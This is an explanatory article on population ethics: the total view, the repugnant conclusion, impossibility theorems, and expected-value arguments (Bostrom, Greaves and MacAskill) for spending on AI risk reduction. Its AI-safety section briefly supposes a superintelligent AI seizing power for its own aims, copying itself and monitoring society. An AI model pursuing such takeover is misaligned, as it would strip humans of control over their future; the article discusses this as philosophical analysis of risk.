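# The total view in population ethics and the astronomical-stakes argument for reducing AI risk

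## The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The total view, or totalism, is a theory in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. It holds that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains the greater sum of welfare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and later writers argue from this view that even a small cut in the risk of losing a long human future may outweigh almost any other good, because that future could hold an enormous number of good lives. They count advanced AI among the chief risks of this kind.

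The total view also has an implication that most people find hard to accept. Derek Parfit named it the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and much of the work in population ethics since then has been an attempt to avoid it. How strongly the conclusion counts against the total view depends on what else one would have to accept to avoid it.

### Ranking populations

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. On a numerical scale, a life at zero is neither good nor bad for that person, a life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is bad to live. Where zero falls depends on one's theory of welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, gives the example of a life of a few happy days. A hedonist would count it as worth living, while someone who thinks a good life needs a longer list of goods might not. Arrhenius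 doubts that the puzzles of population ethics depend on exactly where zero falls.

A population axiology ranks outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the welfare of the n people in a population. The total view ranks populations by the sum of these numbers, and the average view ranks them by the sum divided by n. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount c from each person's welfare before summing, so an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above c.

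Suppose world A holds 10 billion people at welfare 100, and world Z holds 2 trillion people at welfare 1. With a critical level of 2, the three views give these values:

| View | Value of a population | World A | World Z | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | w₁ + … + wₙ | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | Z |
| Average | (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n | 100 | 1 | A |
| Critical-level (c = 2) | (w₁ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | −2 × 10¹² | A |

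The critical level reverses the total view's ranking of A and Z because each person in Z now subtracts one unit. The pattern remains, though, because a trillion people at welfare 3 would contribute one unit each and so would still outrank world A. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, accepts that this result is much less repugnant if lives just above the critical level are reasonably good, as the philosopher John Broome supposes they are.

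All three views only rank outcomes. Total utilitarianism adds to the total view the claim that we ought to bring about the best outcome. A person can accept the ranking without this duty, for instance by holding that rights or promises limit what anyone may do to improve the world. The total view also doesn't imply that we should aim for the largest possible population in practice. As the survey article *Population Ethics* points out, extra people on a planet with limited resources may lower everyone else's welfare by more than they add. But the repugnant conclusion remains a problem even without the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that the problem faces every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal.

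### Mere addition

Parfit's repugnant conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This follows from the total view by simple arithmetic. Henry Sidgwick came close to it a century earlier when he observed that utilitarians should want population to grow until total happiness peaks, which may be well after average happiness peaks.

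The natural reaction is to give up the total view. Parfit's mere addition paradox suggests that this is not enough, because the argument reaches the same place without ever assuming that welfare should be summed. With numbers put in, it goes like this:

1. Start with world A, 10 billion people at 100. Add 10 billion people at 40, leaving everybody else as they were, and call the result A+. The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding people with lives worth living, at no cost to anyone, does not make an outcome worse. So A+ is not worse than A.
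2. Compare A+ with world B, which has 20 billion people at 80. The two worlds are the same size, but B has the higher average (80 against 70), the higher total, and perfect equality. A principle with the ungainly name Non-Anti-Egalitarianism ranks B above A+.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B is better than A. This step needs transitivity (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z) and the assumption that any two of these worlds are comparable.

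Repeating this step doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth each time. After 21 rounds, about 21 quadrillion people have a welfare of roughly 0.92 each, and the argument implies that their world is better than A.

The third step's assumption of comparability is a gap in the argument. Parfit argues that "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise. For example, a career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than one as a doctor, which might be no worse than one as a slightly more successful writer, yet the first career is plainly worse than the third. If A and A+ are only imprecisely comparable, B need not be better than A.

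Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap by changing the first step. He starts with one million people at 100, then raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. Huemer argues that this is better, not merely "not worse", because everyone who would exist in either world has reason to favour it. The second step levels everyone to 3, which raises the average from 2 to 3 and the total from 200 million to 300 million, and eliminates inequality. Both steps are now strict improvements, so transitivity alone implies that 100 million people at 3 are better than one million at 100. I find it hard to see this version as a trick, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is bad.

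### What escape costs

People who resist the repugnant conclusion usually reject the addition step. The average view rules it out from the first addition, since adding people at 40 to a world at 100 lowers the average. A critical-level view rules it out later in the chain, when the added people fall below the critical level. Both views imply that adding good lives can make the world worse, which leads to what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

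If we had to add either one million people in torment, at −50, or one billion people with mildly good lives, at 1, to world A, the average view would favor adding the people in torment. They would lower the average from 100 to 99.985, while the billion would lower it to 91. A critical level of 2 gives the same ranking, because the people in torment subtract 52 million units and the people with mildly good lives subtract one billion. The total view favors adding the mildly good lives, which raise the total by one billion units, whereas the torment lowers it by 50 million.

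Critical-level views face a stronger version that needs no background population. Ten billion people at −100 have a critical-level value of about −1.02 × 10¹², while World Z, in which every life is worth living, scores −2 × 10¹². On these views, then, a world of pure torment is better than Z. Parfit thought the label "sadistic" unfair, since people who hold the view would regret the existence of those who suffer, but he could not see how the view could be true. The average view avoids this result, but it implies that if one person exists in agony, creating a million others in very slightly milder agony is an improvement because it raises the average.

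Several philosophers have proposed variable-value views, which treat extra lives much as the total view does when the population is small and much as the average view does when it is large. Arrhenius shows that a version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also implies the sadistic conclusion. For example, if one person has welfare 100, then under one natural setting of Ng's formula, adding two people at +1 yields a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 yields about 94. A version by Theodore Sider satisfies the mere addition principle but can rank an unequal population above an equal one that is the same size and has more total welfare. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, add plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well they live, and find that variable-value views then imply conclusions that ought to trouble anyone who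 rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion.

Critical-range views do somewhat better. They replace the single critical level with a range, and adding a life within that range makes the new world incomparable with the old one. With a suitable range, this avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion. However, it also makes A merely incomparable with Z, while most people who find Z repugnant believe that A is better.

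### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems to the effect that this pattern of trading one bad implication for another is unavoidable. The version in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) does not assume that the repugnant conclusion is false. It relies on a claim that is harder to deny, that one should avoid the very repugnant conclusion. On that conclusion, a world of excellent lives is worse than some world made up of terrible lives and a great many lives barely worth living. The total view implies this. Ten billion people at −100 together with 3 trillion at 1 have a total of 2 × 10¹², twice that of world A.

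No population axiology, Arrhenius proves, satisfies all five of these conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Raising some sufficiently large number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as giving one person a slight gain, however badly off that person is.
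- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one better-off person can be made up for by gains to enough people who are worse off.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of lives, at some negative level, such that adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare, however many.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** For any existing population, some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as a certain number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

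A close variant of the theorem shows roughly how these conditions conflict. The starting world contains excellent lives and a group in torment. By Weak Non-Sadism, replacing the tormented group with a huge crowd whose lives are barely good makes the world no worse. Non-Elitism then permits equalizing everyone's welfare, which lowers the excellent lives and raises the crowd slightly. Repeated use of the two trade-off conditions also permits letting a few people fall into torment so that a very large number gain slightly. By the quality condition, a world of excellent lives alone is at least as good as the result. But the same kind of trade among those excellent lives, with a few falling into torment and very many gaining slightly, leads back to the starting world. This last step needs a slightly more general trade-off condition than Arrhenius's own. If one of the steps also includes a small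 gain for everybody, that step is a strict improvement, and the conditions together imply that the starting world is better than itself.

Weak Non-Sadism may not persuade someone who already thinks that adding good lives can do great harm, because its appeal comes largely from the disputed thought that adding good lives is harmless. A later theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, uses neither Weak Non-Sadism nor the Mere Addition Principle. In their place, it assumes only that some population of very bad lives is worse *by itself* than any population of good ones. It also replaces full transitivity with the weaker requirement that chains of "worse than" never run in a circle. However, it needs a stronger anti-repugnance condition, which concerns what is better to add to an existing population, so it falls short of proving Parfit's original conclusion. It still counts against critical-level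 views, which fail even the weakened condition about bad lives, as the comparison between Z and the world of torment showed.

Arrhenius's theorems assume that gains to some people can compensate for the suffering of others. Knutsson considers such trades immoral when they benefit people whose welfare is already positive by harming someone whose welfare is negative, and he concludes that the theorems pose no problem for views like his. His position is consistent, but it implies that no number of people lifted from barely good lives to excellent ones could justify making one very bad life even slightly worse, and few people seem willing to accept this.

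### Which belief to give up

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have proposed giving up transitivity. A could then be better than Z even though every step from A to Z is an improvement. Huemer objects that a person whose preferences follow such a cycle would pay a little to trade A for C, a little more to trade C for B, and more again to trade B for A, ending up with A again and less money. His second argument supposes that four unrelated things form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A. Then A and C together are better than B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B and D together are also better than A and C together, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Defenders of cycles can reject the premise that better parts make a better combination, though that premise looks about as secure as transitivity.

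Another proposal keeps the total view but questions how welfare adds up. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, observes that totalism leads to the repugnant conclusion only if welfare behaves like the real numbers, where enough copies of any positive amount, however small, exceed any other amount. Suppose instead that welfare has an important component, covering things like friendship and knowledge, and a trivial one, covering mild pleasures, and that sums are ranked by the important component first, with the trivial one used only to break ties. If an excellent life is (1, 50) and a life barely worth living is (0, 1), then ten billion excellent lives sum to 10¹⁰ on the important component, while any number of barely good lives sums to zero on it. The excellent lives therefore have the greater total, and totalism ranks them above Z, however large Z is. In separate work, Nebel asks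 the prior question of whether welfare can be summed across people at all.

Nebel acknowledges that the simple version of this ordering is too extreme, because the smallest amount of an important good would outweigh any quantity of lesser ones. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, describe a case in which one well-off person gains an extra minute of opera while everybody else goes from mild comfort to lifelong intestinal pain. If opera belongs to the higher category and the pain to the lower, the trade is an improvement. The ordering also has a continuity problem. If one can move from excellent lives to drab ones by tiny steps, then at some step a tiny difference in quality has to matter more than any difference in number. Parfit's late answer was that no such sharp point exists, only zones in which lives are imprecisely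 equal in value. The choice between these proposals may matter less than it seems for the argument about humanity's future, since on Nebel's view more excellent lives are still better than fewer.

Huemer and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accept the repugnant conclusion and argue that the intuition against it is unreliable. People asked to compare A and Z tend to imagine living in each, which ignores how many people there are. They also cannot picture the difference between a billion and a trillion, and they may hear "barely worth living" as "bad". Tännsjö has also suggested that the lives of affluent people today may not be much better than barely worth living. Parfit replied that one need not be able to picture a trillion people to understand the belief that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be enough. His reply does show that the belief is intelligible, but Huemer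 questioned whether we should trust it.

Nebel raises a more specific difficulty for the suggestion about affluent lives. On the total view, 2 trillion people at −1 is a worse outcome than 10 billion people at −100. If ordinary comfortable lives sit just above zero, then enough lives only slightly worse than those could together be worse than billions of lives of torture. Raising the bar for a life worth living therefore makes Z easier to accept but makes this mirror-image conclusion harder to accept.

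The most recent response is to stop treating the repugnant conclusion as a test. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others who agreed that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the conclusion. They also agreed that the fact that plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the total view, and they agreed for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some think populations like Z could never exist, and some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. When Spears (2021) posted a summary online, one reader agreed with every claim in the paper but objected that it contained little argument and relied on the standing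 of its signatories. The signatories were not a sample of the field, so the statement is weak evidence of what most specialists believe, but it is better evidence that rejecting totalism over the repugnant conclusion is no longer the default among people who work on the subject.

Budolfson and Spears point out that real choices add people to a world that already contains others, and that rivals of the total view then produce repugnant results too. Suppose 4 trillion people already exist at welfare zero. Adding the population of A brings the average to about 0.25, while adding the population of Z brings it to about 0.33, so even the average view implies that it is better to add Z. If this is right, avoiding the repugnant conclusion cannot be a reason to prefer the average view to the total view. The argument is weaker against critical-level views. With a critical level of 2, a life at welfare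 1 subtracts one unit no matter who else exists, and Budolfson and Spears's proof covers such views only because they reset the zero of the welfare scale to the critical level.

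## From summed welfare to astronomical stakes

The total view ranks outcomes, but it leaves open how large the future could be, how much anyone can affect it, and how to choose when the results are uncertain. The argument for reducing AI risk fills these gaps with three further claims. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Adding good lives makes an outcome better in proportion to their number.
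2. The future could hold astronomically many good lives.
3. We can change the chance of getting that future, notably through how we handle AI.
4. We should rank options by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

Together these premises imply that raising the chance of a future with N good lives by Δp is worth Δp × N good lives. If N is a trillion, raising the chance by one in a million is worth as much as a million good lives. The total view supplies the first premise by making value proportional to the number of good lives, at least when they have equal welfare. On variable-value views, a very large N may not be worth much more than a moderately large one. Ranking by expected value makes even a minute change in probability count in proportion to its size.

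### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the observation that stars are burning through energy that a more advanced civilization could use to support people. Every year without such a civilization therefore has a cost in good lives that never begin. His estimate of the cost goes as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
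2. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Computers around all the stars could perform 10⁵⁵.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once.
4. If each mind lives for about a century, each century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives per second (the division comes to 3 × 10²⁸).

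Because some may doubt that such computers are possible, or that a simulated mind would have any welfare, Bostrom adds an estimate that uses only biological humans. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but this makes no difference to the rest of the argument. He also mentions a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century but declines to rely on it, because it assumes that a civilization could put all the lost energy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that.

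The argument also assumes that these lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption because people commonly suppose that even current lives typically are, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least the minimal conditions for such lives.

### Why safety outweighs speed

On these numbers, anything that brings settlement forward by one second, such as a tiny boost to economic productivity, would add 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ on the biological estimate. Bostrom sets out the inference that a utilitarian should therefore try to speed up technology, but rejects it because it ignores the chance that humanity never settles space.

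Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices could realistically speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. Suppose that settlement happens with probability p and then yields value at a steady rate for T years, and that a delay of d years simply removes d years of that value. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p × (T − d). When p is close to 1, raising it by one percentage point makes up for a delay of about 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, this is 10 million years, and Bostrom accordingly puts the value of a percentage point at "over 10 million years" of delay. The case for safety is even stronger when p starts lower, since at p = 0.5 the same percentage point makes up for a delay of nearly 20 million years. With p close to 1, raising the probability of success by one in a billion is enough to make up for a one-year delay.

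Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, though he adds that someone concerned only with existing people has more reason to speed up technological development. His argument does not support halting technology permanently, because a civilization that never develops the means to settle space forgoes nearly all of the lives in the calculation, much as an extinct one would.

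The conclusion doesn't require a utilitarian account of what makes a life good. Bostrom allows that welfare could include meaningful relationships, noble character and aesthetic appreciation. He does need to assume that good lives don't count for less because many others exist or because they come later. He thinks the conclusion could survive some discounting of later lives, but the rate would have to be very low. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of steady value is worth only about 100 undiscounted years, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept in *The case for strong longtermism* that even a modest positive rate would defeat the argument. They reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject discounting welfare merely because it lies in the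 future. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists only 38% endorsed a zero rate.

### Existential risk and Maxipok

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) showed that the argument doesn't need space settlement. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people throughout. At a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

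He makes the same point with digital minds, for which his lower bound is 10⁵² lives. Giving that figure only a 1% chance of being correct, he values reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The inputs multiply to 10³⁰, so his figure is ten billion times too low. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the exact numbers matter little when they are this large.

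To show why extinction differs from other disasters, Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion. The war that kills everyone would add 80 million deaths and also prevent all later lives, which Bostrom puts at 10¹⁶. The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually rebuild.

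Besides extinction, Bostrom counts as existential risks a civilization that stagnates permanently, one that reaches its full technological powers in a dismally flawed form, and one that starts out well but later ruins its prospects for good. He expects most of the risk to come from human activity, because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies. Machine intelligence is among the technologies that worry him. The emphasis has since moved further toward AI, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists regard it as the leading source of existential risk this century. The paper adds that doubts about the arguments for AI risk may therefore also weaken the broader case for longtermism.

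Because the potential loss is so large, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This is easier to apply than maximizing expected value because it doesn't require estimating how good the future would be. Bostrom intends the rule for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he says there are other moral ends. Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally acceptable, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule.

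### How many future lives to expect

Greaves and MacAskill aimed to make the argument more rigorous and to compare it with a real alternative use of money. Their thesis, strong longtermism, is roughly that effects on the far future, which starts about 100 years from now, are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. More exactly, they claim that in those decisions any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. The figures below come from their 2021 working paper, which later became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

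Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives using six scenarios from work by Newberry. In each scenario, this number is the duration multiplied by the number of lives the setting can support per century.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
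| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude that the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest one a person takes at all seriously. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives, while a 50% credence that there will be no future lives only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and say that any reasonable figure must be substantially higher.

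They recognize the worry that tiny credences in speculative scenarios would determine the results, so they repeat each calculation with two smaller estimates. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, follows from a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth, has no digital descendants, and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also reach 10¹⁴, but from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people per century.

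### The AI calculation

The money could instead fund the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper bound on what $100 can do in the near future, though they accept that a more speculative near-term project might do better.

To do more good than near-term spending, spending on the far future must have lasting effects. Most effects probably fade, or at least become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which the world would be very unlikely to leave once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. They argue that control of civilization by a superintelligent AI could be another, because such a system could copy itself indefinitely, monitor all of society and never die of old age. The AI might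 take power to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian leader might use it to entrench a regime and then hand over control to it. If we can affect which of these states the world enters, the effect could last as long as civilization does.

They estimate the value of AI safety spending in four steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is 0.1%.
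2. Well-targeted spending of $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. It therefore reduces the risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵.
3. Since $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, it reduces the risk by 10⁻¹².
4. Multiplying 10⁻¹² by the expected number of future lives gives the equivalent of a trillion lives saved on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate, and 100 on the restricted one.

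The third step assumes that a small donation achieves proportionally as much as a large one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is roughly right, and that returns are more likely to diminish than to increase as spending grows.

They run similar calculations for detecting the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. The bednet row counts only near-future benefits.

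| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three projects beat bednets on the main and low estimates, but on the restricted estimate only AI does, by a factor of 4,000. The AI row also has the least evidence behind it. Asteroid estimates can draw on records of what detection costs and estimates of how often large asteroids strike, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates for AI. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment.

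The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would be at least as bad as extinction. An AI takeover might not be, because the AI might go on to create an enormous population of flourishing digital minds, and on the total view their welfare counts as much as ours.

### How sceptical one would have to be

Greaves and MacAskill also describe assumptions under which bednets would save more lives per dollar. Suppose the expected number of future lives is only 10¹⁴, the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. Then $1 billion reduces the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, and $100 reduces it by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, $100 saves 0.001 lives in expectation, 25 times fewer than if it were spent on bednets.

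They consider this combination unreasonable but grant that this is contentious. The combination matters because changing any one of the inputs puts the result above that for bednets. Raising only the risk, back to 0.1%, gives 0.1 lives per $100, four times the figure for bednets. Restoring only the 1% effectiveness of spending gives one life, and raising only the population to 10¹⁸ gives ten. A sceptic who accepts the rest of the framework therefore has to doubt all three inputs at once. This is less demanding than it may sound, because someone who doubts that anyone knows how to make advanced AI safe could put the effectiveness of spending far below 0.001%, or think that it might do harm. On the restricted estimate with a 0.1% risk, bednets save more lives for the same money if $1 billion removes less than 0.00025% of the risk.

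Someone sceptical of current projects could still fund research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill infer that to reject their argument on grounds of intractability, one would have to think that nothing we could do now would appreciably affect the far future, and be nearly certain that no opportunity to do so will arise later. Both research and investment depend on later governments or donors acting on what they learn and using the money well.

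### Risk and spending since 2021

The 0.1% risk was cautious compared with the expert estimates available in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill cited a 2018 paper that surveyed 352 AI researchers and a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, each with a median estimate of 5%. They also noted that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a key focus on the issue, spent under $30 million a year on it. These figures are now out of date, since the surveys predate recent AI systems and the spending figure is from 2020.

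The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more. That is at least three times the 0.1% in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, which covers a century. Economists still cite a median of 5% as a summary of expert opinion, and using it in place of 0.1% would multiply every figure in the AI row by 50. None of these numbers comes from a record of past catastrophes, so they are better evidence of what informed people believe than of how large the risk is.

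More spending would tend to weaken the result, since the best opportunities usually get funded first. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and don't reach a firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

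Jones asks how much spending would be justified. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, the later version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

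MacAskill made a similar calculation in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He estimated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country, and added that he doesn't expect anyone to spend that much. Both his figure and Jones's count only the value that people alive today place on their own survival and leave out future generations.

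## Does the case for reducing AI risk need the total view?

The calculations for AI safety spending assume that adding good lives makes an outcome better, and many people deny this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so it is no loss if a happy person never comes to exist. This view removes most of the value in the calculations. But some AI catastrophes would leave behind a huge population with bad lives, and nearly all AI catastrophes threaten people alive now, so there may still be a different case for reducing AI risk.

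### Neutrality about making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces such views to the claims that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person, and that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. The second claim is attractive because if existing were better for someone, not existing would seemingly be worse for a person who doesn't exist. Together the claims imply that creating a happy person does not improve the world.

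Person-affecting views also avoid some extreme demands. Suppose humanity will die out in a century unless everyone alive accepts a life barely worth living. If they accept, a billion years of wonderful lives will follow. Total utilitarianism requires the sacrifice. "Hard" person-affecting views forbid it, because it harms existing people for the sake of people who would not otherwise exist. "Soft" views may permit it but do not require it.

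The best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit describes Clare, who can conceive a child now or wait two months. A child conceived now would have a disease and die at forty, while a child conceived later would live to eighty. Most people think Clare should wait. But these would be two different children, and the first would have a life well worth living, so conceiving now would not be worse for anyone.

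Narrow person-affecting views accept this result and permit either choice. Wide views treat the two possible children as counterparts and compare their welfare as if they were one person, which implies that Clare should wait. The difference matters greatly for long-term policy because, as Bostrom noted in 2003, almost any action with a significant effect on the future changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. Different people will therefore exist in the far future depending on what we do, and on a narrow view hardly anything we do can make those people worse off.

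Miserable lives create another difficulty. If extra people don't count at all, it is wrong to make existing people even slightly worse off to prevent the creation of millions of people in agony. To avoid this, many philosophers hold that a life's misery would be a reason not to create it, but its happiness would be no reason to create it. This asymmetry is hard to derive from the two claims above, because if existing can't be better for a person than never existing, it presumably can't be worse either. Bader's *The asymmetry* uses a person-affecting view to explain only half of it and relies on a separate consistency requirement for the other half.

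Now suppose everyone alive lives a full life but nobody has any more children, so humanity dies out painlessly. On the total view, this loses nearly all of the future's value. On a symmetric person-affecting view, narrow or wide, it is no worse than survival, apart from any distress it causes the last generation. Sudden death would be different, since it would take years of life from existing people.

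Any long future will contain some miserable lives. On what Thornley calls "very hard" asymmetric views, no number of extra happy lives can justify creating a miserable one, so it seems that, other things being equal, humanity ought to die out. Hard and soft views permit us to continue if the good lives are good enough, but they don't require it.

Thornley thinks the attractions of person-affecting views are largely illusory. Thornley argues that if one person could divide into two, these views would either face versions of the total view's problems or violate the spirit of the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. A related worry is that these views make our duties depend on who is identical to whom, a question that may have no answer. Imaginary cases of division will not persuade everyone, but these views' implications for extinction are a serious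 problem even without them.

*The Time Relative Account of Interests* defends a mixed view, on which there are reasons to create good lives, but reasons to benefit particular individuals are sometimes stronger. Someone who gives each extra life only a thousandth of the usual weight still has as much reason to protect a future of 10¹⁴ lives as they would have to protect one of 10¹¹ lives at full weight.

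### How the average view caps the stakes

On the average view, the value of the future does not grow in proportion to its size. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. Suppose their average welfare was 20 and future lives would average 60. If humanity ended now, the average over all of history would stay at 20. With 10¹² future lives it would reach 56.4, and with 10¹⁴ it would reach 59.96. Increasing the number to 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, would add only 0.04. In this example, survival would add at most 40 points to the average, and it would add nothing if future lives were no better than past ones.

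Even with this cap, AI spending can still do more good than bednets on the average view, because that view dilutes near-term benefits too. Suppose that saving a life adds 20 units to one person's welfare, that the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and that $100 reduces this risk by 10⁻¹² if spent on AI or saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets. AI spending then raises the expected average about 4,000 times as much as bednets do if there would be 10¹⁴ future lives, and about 8,000 times as much if there would be 10²⁴. On the total view, the same increase in population multiplies the advantage by ten billion. If the risk of extinction were 10%, both average-view figures would fall to about 80, because saving a life raises the average more when few other people ever live.

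The cap also depends on how many lives already count toward the average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a background population that our choices don't affect. If it has B members with average welfare a, adding n lives at welfare w changes the average by

n(w − a) / (B + n).

When B is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/B, which grows in proportion to n. The average view then ranks options as a critical-level view with critical level a would. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. The 10¹¹ humans who have lived are too few, but counting past animals would make B far larger. If those animals had an average welfare near zero, the average view would rank futures much as the total view does, at least until n approached B.

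### When a large population exists either way

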